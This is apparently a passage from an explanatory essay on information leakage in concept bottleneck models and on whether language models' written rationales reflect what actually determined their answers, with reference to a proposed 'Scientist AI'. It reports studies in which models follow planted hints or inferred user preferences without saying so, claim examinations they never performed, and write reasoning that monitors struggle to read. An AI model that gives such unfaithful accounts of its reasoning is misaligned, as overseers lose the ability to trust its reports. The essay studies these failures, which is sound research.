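*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), by Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga, defines two kinds of leakage using mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Task leakage occurs when the predicted concept carries more information about the answer than the true concept does. In the hospital example, the true concept carries none and the score carries one bit, enough to determine the answer. In inter-concept leakage, the extra information is about other concepts.

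### From early warnings to measurements

The first warnings came soon after the original paper. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Andrei Margeloiu and co-authors used the same bird and knee tasks and found that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the images. One likely reason is that all the training photographs of a bird species had the same concept labels. A network could therefore predict "red wing" correctly when the wing was out of sight, by recognising the species. The explanation would then present the wing colour as evidence for the species, although the network had inferred the colour from the species.

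Other early studies gave the second network only concepts known to be irrelevant to the task and measured how accurate it remained. Such a test might catch the example in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), where a model improves its prediction that a person is male by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". Accuracy alone would not reveal this leakage, because leakage tends to leave accuracy unchanged or improve it.

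That paper turns the test into a single number. It ranks the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the answer, then adds them one at a time, starting with the weakest. At each stage, it compares the accuracy achievable with the learned scores to that achievable with the true values. The average of the positive gaps is zero if the learned scores never do better than the true values, and close to 1 if they leak heavily.

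*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) traces the problem to training, which requires a concept's score to contain enough information to predict the concept but does not stop it from containing anything else. The paper proposes penalising this extra information. It also warns that models which represent each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single score may leak more, since a list has more room for other information.

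*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs. Its first measure is how much more information a predicted concept carries about the answer than the true concept does. The second applies the same comparison to pairs of concepts.

| Design | Leakage about the answer | Leakage between concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embedding (a list of numbers per concept) | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
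| Probabilistic concept bottleneck | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based concept bottleneck | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

The concept embedding model leaked nearly twice as much information about the answer as the standard model, as we would expect from the earlier paper, although each figure comes from a single training run. The energy-based model's concepts contain little extra information because it predicts the answer from the image, not from its concepts. A reader who chose a model by its leakage score would therefore pick the one whose explanations have the least to do with its answers.

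Measurements of leakage are also estimates, because researchers usually train another classifier to extract the information in a set of scores, and a weak classifier will miss some of it. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) found that the choice of classifier affected the stability of its measure, and that leakage depended strongly on the number of features and concepts. The researchers tested the measure mainly on synthetic data, where they could control the leakage.

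### When a true correction makes the answer worse

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* found that accuracy generally rose as experimenters corrected more concepts, across several models and datasets. But on a dataset whose concepts left out something relevant, none of the models became as accurate as a predictor trained on the true concepts.

In a standard model, correcting one concept leaves the others unchanged. Some newer designs are meant to get more from each correction by updating related concepts too. A stochastic concept bottleneck model learns how concepts vary together, so correcting one also updates those correlated with it. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) instead arranges the concepts in a causal graph, so a correction affects only the concepts and answers downstream of the corrected concept. In the paper's tests, this design gained more accuracy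 from fewer corrections than the alternatives, including the stochastic model.

The tests corrected concepts from the top of the graph downwards and measured accuracy on the variables below, which suits a model that passes corrections in that direction. But updating only downstream variables is not always right. Suppose the model has misread an article and recorded that the pharmacologist endorsed compound C. When a person corrects the record to "did not endorse", the probability that C works should fall from 0.63 to about 0.10, even though the endorsement is an effect and not a cause, because the correction is a new observation. The causal design treats it as an intervention, which would be appropriate only if someone had forced the pharmacologist to stay silent.

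Adding unnamed information makes the effects of corrections harder to predict. Many designers give the second network a side channel, also called a residual or bypass, which carries information from the input that the named concepts leave out. This restores the accuracy lost when the concepts are incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that such leakage can be harmless if the side channel contains all the information about the answer that the concepts lack, and if each concept's contribution stays in its own score.

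Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, proved that this isn't enough. They constructed cases in which the second condition holds exactly and the first almost exactly, yet correcting a concept does arbitrarily large damage. Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote the paper, which revises his own proposal.

In a simpler case, suppose the answer depends only on whether a compound works, and the first network gets this wrong for 10 of 100 compounds. The side channel flags those 10, and the second network reverses its answer for flagged compounds, so all 100 answers are right. If a pharmacologist then corrects the 10 mistaken concept values, the flags remain, so the second network reverses the corrected values and gets all 10 wrong.

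Verghese and colleagues tested whether correcting named concepts can make models with side channels perform worse. They first used artificial data with two to 15 unnamed concepts and five named ones, few enough to test every order of correction. With ordinary training, 84 per cent of the orders included a point at which the model did worse than with no corrections. Such orders were more common when the answer depended more on the unnamed concepts.

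They then trained models on the bird photographs with 80 different sets of 50 concepts, and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. After ordinary training, correcting all 50 concepts made the average penalty on the answer rise by 0.0198. Training the models to do well once every concept was correct made it fall by 0.0019 instead. But along 91.2 per cent of the orders, the model still did worse at some stage than with no corrections. Adding a second training term, which penalises any single correction that makes the answer worse, reduced that share to 51.4 per cent.

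These percentages overstate the problem because they count any increase in the penalty, however small. The largest increase along an order averaged 0.0054 without the second term and 0.0004 with it. Still, people will seldom check all 50 concepts, so they will encounter the intermediate stages. For an ideal Bayesian predictor, learning a fact never makes predictions worse on average. If learning a concept's true value does make the network's predictions worse on average, the network is using the concept in some way that its name doesn't convey.

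None of this showed in accuracy, which was 77.9 per cent after ordinary training, 78.2 per cent with the first term and 78.1 per cent with both. The training that made corrections safer also made the concept predictions slightly less accurate than they were after ordinary training.

### Training the answer and explanation to change together

If a network can pass information through its named variables unnoticed, one response is to train it on the interventions a tester would use. Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) did this for facial expressions in *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations*. Their named variables are action units, the standard muscle movements psychologists use to describe faces, such as raising the cheeks or the corners of the lips.

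The first part of the system turns a picture of a face into a score between 0 and 1 for each action unit. The second part predicts pain or an emotion from these scores. A causal graph lists which units should affect each prediction and whether they count for or against it. During training, the program sets one score at a time to zero and compares the predictions before and after.

Let d be the fall in the prediction's score, and let s be +1 if the unit supports the prediction and −1 if it opposes it. For a unit that the graph marks as a cause, the penalty is

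max(0, γ − s × d),

where γ is the smallest change that training accepts. With γ = 1, a supporting unit whose removal lowers the score by 0.6 has a penalty of 0.4. For a unit that the graph marks as irrelevant, the penalty is d², so any change counts against the network. The second penalty is necessary because a network could satisfy the first by reacting to every unit. In an early version that gave it too little weight, only 32 per cent of the tests on irrelevant units left the prediction roughly unchanged. A heavier weight raised this to 91 per cent.

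Pain provided an unusually good test because the dataset's pain score is a fixed formula involving six action units, so the correct causes of the label are known. Huynh and colleagues used 48,398 video frames of 25 people and, for each person, tested a model trained on the others. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the units the model relied on and the six in the formula rose from 0.08 without the extra penalties to 0.57 with them.

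The model became slightly worse at detecting pain. The probability that it scored a randomly chosen painful frame higher than a painless one fell from 0.83 to 0.79. The original model detected pain fairly well while relying mostly on the wrong units, so its accuracy did not indicate whether its explanations were correct.

No formula defines the label for emotions, so the researchers had to find a graph. They learned one from data that another AI model had annotated and compared it with a published expert scheme. For a separate set of videos, the table shows how many of the graph's causes the model relied on and what fraction of the units it relied on were active in the face.

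| Training | Agreement with the graph | Fraction of units active |
|---|---|---|
| No extra penalties | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Learned graph | 0.84 | 0.24 |
| Scrambled graph | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Expert graph | 0.74 | 0.59 |

The first three rows measure agreement with the learned graph, and the last row measures agreement with the expert graph. The model trained on a scrambled graph agreed with that graph at 0.71, so the method makes a network follow whatever graph it receives, even a wrong one, as Huynh and colleagues acknowledge. Most of the improvement in the last column comes from the better graph rather than the training, since the fraction was already 0.50 with the expert graph and no extra penalties.

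### What "faithful by construction" covers

Huynh and colleagues' explanation was at first a set of scores. They then added a small language model that writes a sentence naming the active units. When they trained it to write freely and then removed a unit, the model stopped mentioning that unit only 6 per cent of the time. It had learned which units people usually mention together, and named those.

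They therefore added a gate that makes the language model less likely to name a unit when the unit's score is below 0.5. They call the resulting text "faithful by construction". With the gate, removing a relevant unit also removed its name from the text in 62 per cent of tests. In 64 per cent of the tests on irrelevant units, the text kept the names of the relevant ones. The 62 per cent is well short of 100 partly because the language model often hadn't named the unit before it was removed.

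The phrase describes a narrow guarantee. The gate strongly discourages the text from naming a unit that the model scored as inactive. It doesn't ensure that the text names every unit that mattered, or that the units it names mattered. The paper's example of a typical rationale attributes happiness to a dropped jaw, raised lip corners and pressed lips, whereas the expert pattern for happiness is raised cheeks and raised lip corners. The emotion named in the text always matches the prediction, but only because the program copies it.

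The gate also does not show that a score represents the muscle movement it is named after. The scores are soft, so they could leak information, just as 0.61 and 0.64 did for the two hospitals.

For comparison, the researchers gave an ordinary language model a written list of active units, removed one, and asked again for the emotion. Its prediction changed as the graph required in 57 per cent of tests on relevant units and stayed the same in 72 per cent of tests on irrelevant ones. This isn't the same test, because it tracks the prediction rather than the text, but it shows that similar figures are possible without training for faithfulness. The advantage of the researchers' own system is that an experimenter can intervene between the image and the answer. Huynh and colleagues accept that greater consistency isn't one of its advantages.

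A similar penalty could remove the idle explanation for compound C by requiring, during training, that switching "C works" from false to true raise the trial's chance of success. However, someone would have to supply the graph that specifies this change, and the scrambled graph shows what happens if the supplied graph is wrong. The penalty could also conflict with the Scientist AI's objective, whose only minimum is supposed to be the Bayesian posterior. If the evidence suggested that C's effect was irrelevant to the trial, as at the two hospitals, a penalty requiring an effect would push the Predictor away from the right answer.

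### Objections that remain

The Scientist AI also has a side channel, because when latent statements are added to the context, the Predictor's input still includes the rest of the context. If the context mentions the hospital whose monitors always show a fall in blood pressure, the Predictor can give a chance of success near 1 whether or not C works. The trace might still include "C lowers blood pressure", because the pharmacologist's assertion makes that statement mandatory.

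A reader who compared the two conditional probabilities would notice that the statement had no effect on the answer, but would not learn that the hospital was the reason. A better explanation would include "the monitors at this hospital always show a fall". The 2025 requirement that explanations reduce uncertainty might not produce this explanation, because the context has already removed the uncertainty. Hiding the context at the last step would make the answer depend only on the latent statements. Experience with concept bottlenecks suggests that this would reduce accuracy unless the statements captured nearly everything relevant.

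The direct answer does not use the latent statements. If the Predictor gives 0.48 in a single pass, a trace that also leads to 0.48 shows how someone could justify the number, but the network may have reached it differently. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues conceded that the intuitive answer, which is often the more precise one, "will generally remain uninterpretable". They compared it to a physicist's guess about a splash, made by intuition despite knowing the equations for flowing water. Users could request more detailed explanations, which would add evidence for the claim but would not record the single pass.

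Another objection is that a variable may not mean in the model what its name means to a reader. Semantic anchoring, the pressure to fit all the related evidence, is supposed to ensure that "C lowers blood pressure" has its ordinary meaning. But leakage shows that a variable can match its name almost perfectly and still carry other information, as the score at the hospitals did while never being more than 0.02 from the correct value.

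The Scientist AI has some protection against that trick because it draws a truth value for each statement before answering, so the Predictor receives "true" or "false" rather than a score such as 0.64 or 0.61. If the chances of success are 0.7 and 0.1 for the two truth values, the difference between those scores would change the averaged answer by less than 0.02, far too little to encode the result. This makes the latent statements more like hard concepts than soft ones. The context and the Explainer's choice of statements could still carry extra information.

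Bengio and colleagues reply that a drift in meaning threatens safety only if many variables drift in a coordinated way towards the same harm. They also argue that where a meaning is uncertain, the Predictor should spread its probability over the possible readings and the safety check should become stricter. This might protect an operator from a harmful action, but it wouldn't help a pharmacologist who wants to know whether the 0.63 refers to the drug or to her colleagues' opinion of it.

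Finally, the Explainer can't reveal beliefs that no sentence expresses, as Bengio and colleagues concede. They worry most about a process inside the network that pursues its own goal, producing coherent explanations while underestimating the harm of certain actions. They reply that serious harm would take many coordinated errors, that training penalises such errors, and that networks which make them should be rare among those with the same training loss. The bound in their safety theorem depends on that rarity, and on training not happening to favour such networks. A small bound would mean that hidden beliefs are less likely to cause a catastrophe, but it wouldn't make them easier to find.

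## Do the reasons that language models write match what determined their answers?

No results from a trained Predictor are public, so the best evidence about explanations in words comes from chatbots. Many of them write a rationale, usually called a chain of thought, before they answer. As the calculation for compound D showed, a rationale is a latent variable made of text. Since 2023, researchers have run experiments in which they change the question or, with many models, the rationale, and then see whether the answer changes.

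### How to test a rationale from outside

In a causal graph of the process, one arrow runs from the question to the rationale and another from the rationale to the answer. If there were no other arrows, the question could affect the answer only through the rationale. But the network's input still includes the question when the network produces the answer, so a third arrow runs directly from the question to the answer, like the side channel in a concept bottleneck model. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* reads one of the earliest experiments as a rejection of the graph without the third arrow.

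Suppose a chatbot reads that a pharmacologist has endorsed compound C. It writes in its rationale that C works with probability 0.63, then gives the trial a 0.48 chance of success. An experimenter can change 0.63 to 0.17 in the rationale and let the chatbot finish. If the answer depends on that number, the answer should fall to about 0.20. If the answer stays at 0.48, the chatbot may not have needed the text, or it may have corrected the altered number without saying so. Cutting the rationale short, or replacing it with dots, tests whether the chatbot needs it. If paraphrasing the rationale changes the answer, the exact wording carried information that a reader would probably have missed.

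The experimenter can also add a hint to the question, such as "the manufacturer expects the trial to succeed", without editing the rationale. If the answer rises to 0.70 while the rationale still discusses only the pharmacologist, the rationale has left out something that changed the answer, though the rest of it may still be accurate. A hint test detects only the influences that somebody thought to include.

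A counterfactual test changes a detail of the case and checks whether the explanation would have led a reader to expect the new answer. If the chatbot attributes its answer of 0.48 to the pharmacologist's endorsement, replacing the endorsement with a denial should lower the answer, and changing the journal's name should not. An explanation can pass this test and still describe the wrong process, because different processes can give the same answers.

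All these tests compare a model's outputs with each other. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites an objection by Parcalabescu and Frank that the tests therefore measure consistency, not how the model works inside. So failing a test is stronger evidence against an explanation than passing is for it.

### Allowing for answers that would have changed anyway

Language models often answer the same question differently on a second attempt, so a hint doesn't cause every change that follows it. For example, an experimenter could ask a model 1,000 pharmacology questions with four options each, once without a hint and then again with a note that a professor favours one of the three options the model didn't choose. The model might switch to the professor's option on 240 questions and to one of the other two on 80.

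Nothing in the prompt favoured those other two options, so the 80 changes to them are presumably due to chance. That is about 40 per option, so chance would also account for about 40 of the 240 changes to the professor's option. The hint caused the remaining 200. If 60 rationales give the professor's opinion as a reason, the raw disclosure rate is 60/240, or 25 per cent, and the corrected rate is 60/200, or 30 per cent.

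In general, let n be the number of options, p the share of answers that move to the hinted option and q the share that move to any other. The correction divides the raw rate by

1 − q / ((n − 2) × p),

which here is 1 − 0.08/(2 × 0.24), or 0.83. Chen, Benton and colleagues used this correction in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). It assumes that chance changes are spread evenly over the options. The assumption is doubtful when the hint points to the correct answer, because a model that was wrong the first time may well find the correct answer on a second attempt without help. It is safer to ask every question again without a hint and count how many answers move to the professor's option anyway.

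Researchers usually use another language model to judge whether each rationale mentions the hint. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, compared their judge's decisions with their own labels. The two agreed 80 per cent of the time, but only 36 per cent of the mentions the judge reported were real, and it found only 31 per cent of the real ones. A judge can agree with people often and still be this bad at finding mentions if mentions are rare. Zaman and Srivastava's main results held when they kept only rationales that contained none of the hint's words.

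### From planted hints to ordinary questions

Two papers from 2023 established methods for testing whether a model's stated reasons match what determined its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the correct option was always in the same position. The models often chose that position for the new question, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. Their rationales supported the wrong answers without mentioning the pattern. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues truncated, corrupted and paraphrased the rationales of Claude models. The answer depended on the rationale much more for some tasks than for others, and on most tasks it depended on the rationale less in larger models. According to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), in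 a later experiment corrupting a step stopped affecting the answer about 70 to 85 per cent of the way through a rationale.

Chen and colleagues applied the hint test to models trained to reason at length. They used six kinds of hint, from a user's suggestion to program code that revealed the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only about 25 per cent of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39 per cent. Reasoning models still seem to disclose more than ordinary ones. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier comparison, limited to one type of hint, in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than their ordinary counterparts.

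Planted hints are artificial, and rationales might be reliable when nobody is trying to mislead the model. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 4,834 pairs of ordinary yes-or-no questions. One question in a pair might ask whether X is south of Y, and the other whether Y is south of X, so that exactly one has the answer "yes".

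Each model answered every question ten times, writing out its reasoning each time. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful if it met three conditions. First, the model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. Second, the model had to lean towards "yes" or "no" on questions of that kind. Third, the correct answer to the question it got wrong more often had to go against that lean.

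For example, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It compared the hemispheres and correctly answered "no". When they reversed the question, it wrote that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and again answered "no", which was wrong. Each rationale looks reasonable on its own, but the second rejects the kind of comparison that the first relies on. The model answered "no" 198 times out of 200 to the first question and 126 times out of 200 to the reverse.

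| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answering without extended thinking | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 0.04% |

These rates are much lower than one might expect from the hint results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet didn't mention most hints, but with extended thinking it had only two unfaithful pairs. The two tests measure different failures, because a reversed pair reveals a problem only if the hidden influence is strong enough to make the answers contradict each other. Some of the original effect also came from ambiguous questions. After Arcuschin and colleagues filtered these out more strictly, the rates across models fell from 3.2–19.6 per cent to 0.04–13.5 per cent.

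Changing the word order might also make a model recall different facts, which would produce contradictions without any rationalisation. In a typical model, 52 per cent of the unfaithful pairs differed only in the facts, such as two release dates for the same film. But in 18 per cent the facts stayed the same and only the argument changed, which recall can't explain. Arcuschin and colleagues also found signs inside the network that the model leaned towards "yes" or "no" before it had written any reasoning.

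They found another kind of mismatch in university competition mathematics. One problem asks for which n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has solutions in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, tried one example for n = 2, which failed. It then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" had ruled out every n from 2 upwards, although its rationale contains no such examination. The final answer, n = 1, is correct. In a separate conversation, the same model classified the step as invalid. In each of the three pairs of models tested, the reasoning model took such shortcuts less often, but each model solved at most 172 problems, so the rates are imprecise.

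### The newest measurements

Hint tests become less informative if newer models stop following hints. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) quote Anthropic's statement that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness" for its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They therefore use a counterfactual test, which doesn't depend on the model making a mistake.

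In their test, a language model might read a patient's profile, predict whether the patient has heart disease, and explain its prediction. A second model, the predictor, then sees another real profile that differs in one or two details and has to guess what the first model will answer. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

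(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the predictor is right 80 per cent of the time without the explanation and 86 per cent with it, the score is 0.06/0.20, or 0.30. Two similar patients usually get the same answer, so a predictor could be right 80 per cent of the time by assuming they will. If the score did not subtract this baseline, a worthless explanation would seem to work well.

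Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. Every model's explanations helped predict its answers, with scores from 0.11 to 0.37. Explanations by other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger. A model's explanation of its own answer therefore contains some information about that model, beyond general knowledge of the subject.

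But between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations misled all five predictors that Mayne and colleagues used. In one case, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions. A reader who believed the explanation would have expected it to go straight on again. Such obvious social preferences were not the main source of misleading explanations, though. When the models predicted people's incomes, their explanations were more often misleading about education and occupation than about sex or race. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign that models have difficulty describing how they use the most relevant facts.

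Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested the rationales of 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. They gave the models cues about a person's preferences, for instance that the user is politically liberal. The cue appeared either in the user's message or in material the model received through a tool, such as an email search. It was either a direct summary of the preference or a set of raw emails or notes from which the model had to infer the preference.

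Gema and colleagues counted only answers where the same model had taken no firm position without the cue. Between 43 and 58 per cent of these answers followed the preference, depending on the condition. The researchers then checked whether the rationale recorded a decision to adapt the answer to the preference. If half of a model's answers follow the preference and 40 per cent of the rationales for those answers record the decision, then 0.5 × (1 − 0.4), or 30 per cent, of all the answers follow the preference without a record of that decision.

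All 15 models recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the preference, and also when it arrived through a tool rather than a user message. The second gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. In every model, the share of all answers that followed the preference without recording the decision was also higher for tools than for user messages. Telling the models that somebody would monitor their reasoning changed that difference by at most 7 points. The measure is strict because it counts a rationale as a failure if it mentions the preference without stating a decision to act on it. A second judge gave higher disclosure rates for every model, so the differences between conditions are more reliable than the absolute rates.

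Current models vary widely in how faithful their written reasoning is. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites a 2026 study by Young in which the faithfulness of 12 open-weight models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent and depended more on how developers had trained a model than on its size. For the leading commercial models, outsiders rely largely on what the developers publish, and *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that none of the leading developers reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was substantially harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6.

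### Is leaving out a cause the same as misstating it?

Barez and colleagues, who include Yoshua Bengio, conclude that rationales are neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretation. They say a faithful rationale must use sound reasoning, include the relevant causes, and contain only claims that affect the answer. If replacing a claim with its opposite leaves the answer unchanged, the claim does not belong in the explanation. By that standard, if a Predictor gives the trial a 0.48 chance of success whether C works or not, its trace should not include "C lowers blood pressure". Barez and colleagues still see rationales as useful for communication, but they object to people treating them as evidence of how a model works, as about a quarter of the 1,000 recent papers they examined did.

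Zaman and Srivastava reply that a short text can't report everything that influenced an answer, so a rationale that omits a hint may only be incomplete. They first reproduced the usual result with three small models. At least 80 per cent of rationales omitted a hint that had changed the answer. They then replaced those rationales with three dots. In many settings, more than 20 per cent of the answers changed, so those answers had depended on the text even though it didn't mention the hint.

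They used causal mediation analysis to separate a hint's direct effect on an answer from its effect through the model's written rationale. Suppose that a model gives option B a probability of 0.10 without a hint. The experimenter adds a hint favouring B but keeps the rationale that the model wrote without it, and the probability rises to 0.25. The direct effect is the increase of 0.15. The experimenter then removes the hint and inserts the rationale that the model wrote after seeing the hint. If the probability of B is now 0.40, the effect through the rationale is 0.30, again measured from 0.10.

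Zaman and Srivastava found that hints attributed to a Stanford professor affected answers through the text of the rationales, even though the rationales never mentioned the professor. This held for all three models on all three sets of questions. When the hint was an answer hidden in the question's metadata, its direct effect on the model's answer was usually larger than its effect through the rationale. One larger reasoning model, Qwen-3-32B, wrote rationales that pushed against that kind of hint.

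This is good evidence that such rationales influence answers, but they can still mislead someone who relies on them. For example, a professor's opinion may lead a model to write a one-sided argument about blood vessels, which then changes the answer without showing that the bias came from the professor.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many rationales for each question and calculated the chance that at least one mentioned the hint. For one model and the professor's hint, this chance reached about 90 per cent with 16 samples. They took the increase as a sign that single rationales are often incomplete. But a model that mentioned the hint at random in 13 per cent of its rationales would have a similar probability, 1 − 0.87^16 or 0.89, of mentioning it at least once in 16 samples. They argue that random mentions would raise the rate similarly for every hint, whereas it barely rose for hints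 in metadata. That argument is weak, because mentions that almost never occur will stay rare in 16 samples too. Whichever explanation is right, users normally see only one rationale.

The distinction between omission and misstatement is still useful, because lack of space can't explain some results. A model that gives two release dates for the same film has stated something false, and so has one that claims to have examined constraints it never examined. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* (Meek et al.) also counts resisting a misleading hint without mentioning it as hidden unfaithfulness. That seems too strict, because a hint that left the answer unchanged may not have been one of its causes.

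Another reply is that faithfulness depends on how hard the task is. Models can answer many multiple-choice questions without writing anything, so the text can be a justification added to an answer that was already settled. But when a model can't do a long calculation without writing down the steps, its answer depends on them. *Claude, GPT, and Gemini All Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) reports that Emmons and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, found rationales to be more faithful when the model needed them to complete the task. The competition mathematics results fit this only partly, because the problems were hard but models still reached correct answers through steps that didn't justify them.

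Emmons and colleagues argue that oversight depends on whether a monitor can detect bad behaviour from the text, even if the text isn't a full account of the computation. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows that a monitor's ability to do this needs its own evidence. A jury of three language models judged analyses of possible security flaws in computer code. The jury saw the code, the rationale and answer in each analysis, and the correct answer. For the analyses by one model, DeepSeek-14B, the jury's verdict matched the human label 42 per cent of the time, while always answering "correct" would have matched 53 per cent. Across the analyses by all three models studied, the jury marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

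In a separate experiment with hints from authorities, a monitor that read the rationales could distinguish answers that had changed from answers that hadn't. But a simple rule based only on the final answer did just as well. A monitor's success is therefore weak evidence that rationales help unless the experimenter also tests a monitor without access to them.

### One belief behind many answers

A stated probability could be informative even if the reasons given for it are not. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a model's answers about a case are consistent with a single underlying degree of belief. They inferred one latent variable from some of the answers, much as a psychologist does with a questionnaire, and used it to predict the others.

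They used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For every case, they asked 16 questions in separate prompts. Some asked for a probability, either as a number or on a verbal scale. Others asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient, or offered a bet. If z is the model's degree of belief, the probability that it takes a particular yes-or-no action follows

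log-odds of acting = a + b × log-odds of z.

The values of a and b depend only on the question, and z depends only on the case. Suppose the question is whether to fund the trial of compound C, with a = 0.69 and b = 1. The model is equally likely to fund the trial or refuse when z is one third, and it funds the trial with probability 0.77 when z is 0.63. A larger b would make the change from refusing to funding more abrupt.

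For the most capable models, this single number predicted the remaining answers well, ordering pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Using two latent variables instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. When Smolin and Wilder predicted the other answers from the stated probability alone, they retained over 90 per cent of the above-chance performance in the best models. Asking a capable model directly for a probability therefore measures its apparent belief almost as well as all the other questions combined.

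Smolin and Wilder described the same decision in three ways that imply the same threshold: act if the probability is above one third, treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or accept a bet at odds of two to one. Weaker models were less consistent across these versions and often accepted the bet only at a higher probability. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models compared in detail, came closest to the instructed threshold in every version.

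Smolin and Wilder also had two models write several rationales about the same case, and asked for a probability several times after each one. About half of the variation in the stated probabilities depended on which rationale the model had written. The written reasoning therefore affects the probability, and a single answer partly reflects the rationale that the model happened to produce. Averaging over several rationales, as in marginalisation, would reduce this dependence.

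None of this shows whether the belief is accurate or what caused it. If a manufacturer's hint raised z from 0.63 to 0.80, a consistent model would give a higher probability, fund the trial more readily and accept worse odds on a bet. All 16 answers would still fit a single belief, but the rationale might not mention the manufacturer.

### What carries over to latent statements

The same hint could affect the Scientist AI without its trace revealing it. Suppose the manufacturer's optimism wrongly raises the Predictor's probability that C works from 0.63 to 0.80. The averaged answer becomes 0.80 × 0.7 + 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.58. The trace would correctly show how 0.80 leads to 0.58, and the direct answer might agree. But unless the Explainer proposed a statement about the manufacturer's influence, a reader would not learn why the probability was 0.80. Splitting an answer into latent statements lets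 a reader check how the probabilities were combined, but it leaves open what determined each probability.

Gema and colleagues found that current models are least likely to disclose an influence when it has to be inferred from raw material. This is another reason for caution, because a Predictor's context would consist of many records, and much of what matters would follow from them only by inference. An operator could test a Predictor in the same way, by adding a record that shouldn't matter and checking which probabilities change and whether any latent statement accounts for the change.

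The failure rates in these studies don't carry over to the Scientist AI. The models studied learned from human text, and most had further training that rewards good answers or responses that people like. The Scientist AI's objective would penalise every wrong probability, including those of the latent statements. A manufacturer's remark would also enter the context as a communication act, which the Predictor should discount if manufacturers are usually optimistic. Whether a trained network would actually discount it needs to be tested, because the chatbot results don't show this.

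Some training methods for ordinary rationales already reward accurate disclosure. According to Arcuschin and colleagues, *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) improved a monitor's accuracy by 35 percentage points. But Zaman and Srivastava warn that training on artificial hints may teach a model to report those hints but not the influences that matter in real use. The same could happen to a Predictor if its developers trained it on the tests they used to evaluate it.

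Latent statements do have a practical advantage over free text. Corrupting a rationale often produces text the model would never have written, and the model may silently correct the error. A statement such as "C lowers blood pressure" has only two values, and the Predictor has to be able to answer with either in its context, so comparing its answers for the two values avoids this problem. Smolin and Wilder's experiment with several rationales could also be adapted by having the Explainer propose different sets of statements for the same query and comparing the averaged answers. If these varied as much as the chatbots' probabilities did from one rationale to another, the answer would depend heavily on which statements the Explainer happened to propose.

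## How can a proposed graph be tested against a network's internal computation?

Two language models can respond in the same way to every change in a question or a rationale and still compute their answers differently. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change something inside them. This is fairly easy because a network is a program that she can pause partway through, edit and resume.

In causal abstraction, a theory that Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed for neural networks, a small causal graph describes a network if intervening on the graph's variables changes the graph's output in the same way that intervening on the corresponding parts of the network's internal state changes the network's output. This graph describes a computation, unlike the graph linking sleep and blood pressure, which describes the world.

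### Swapping part of a computation

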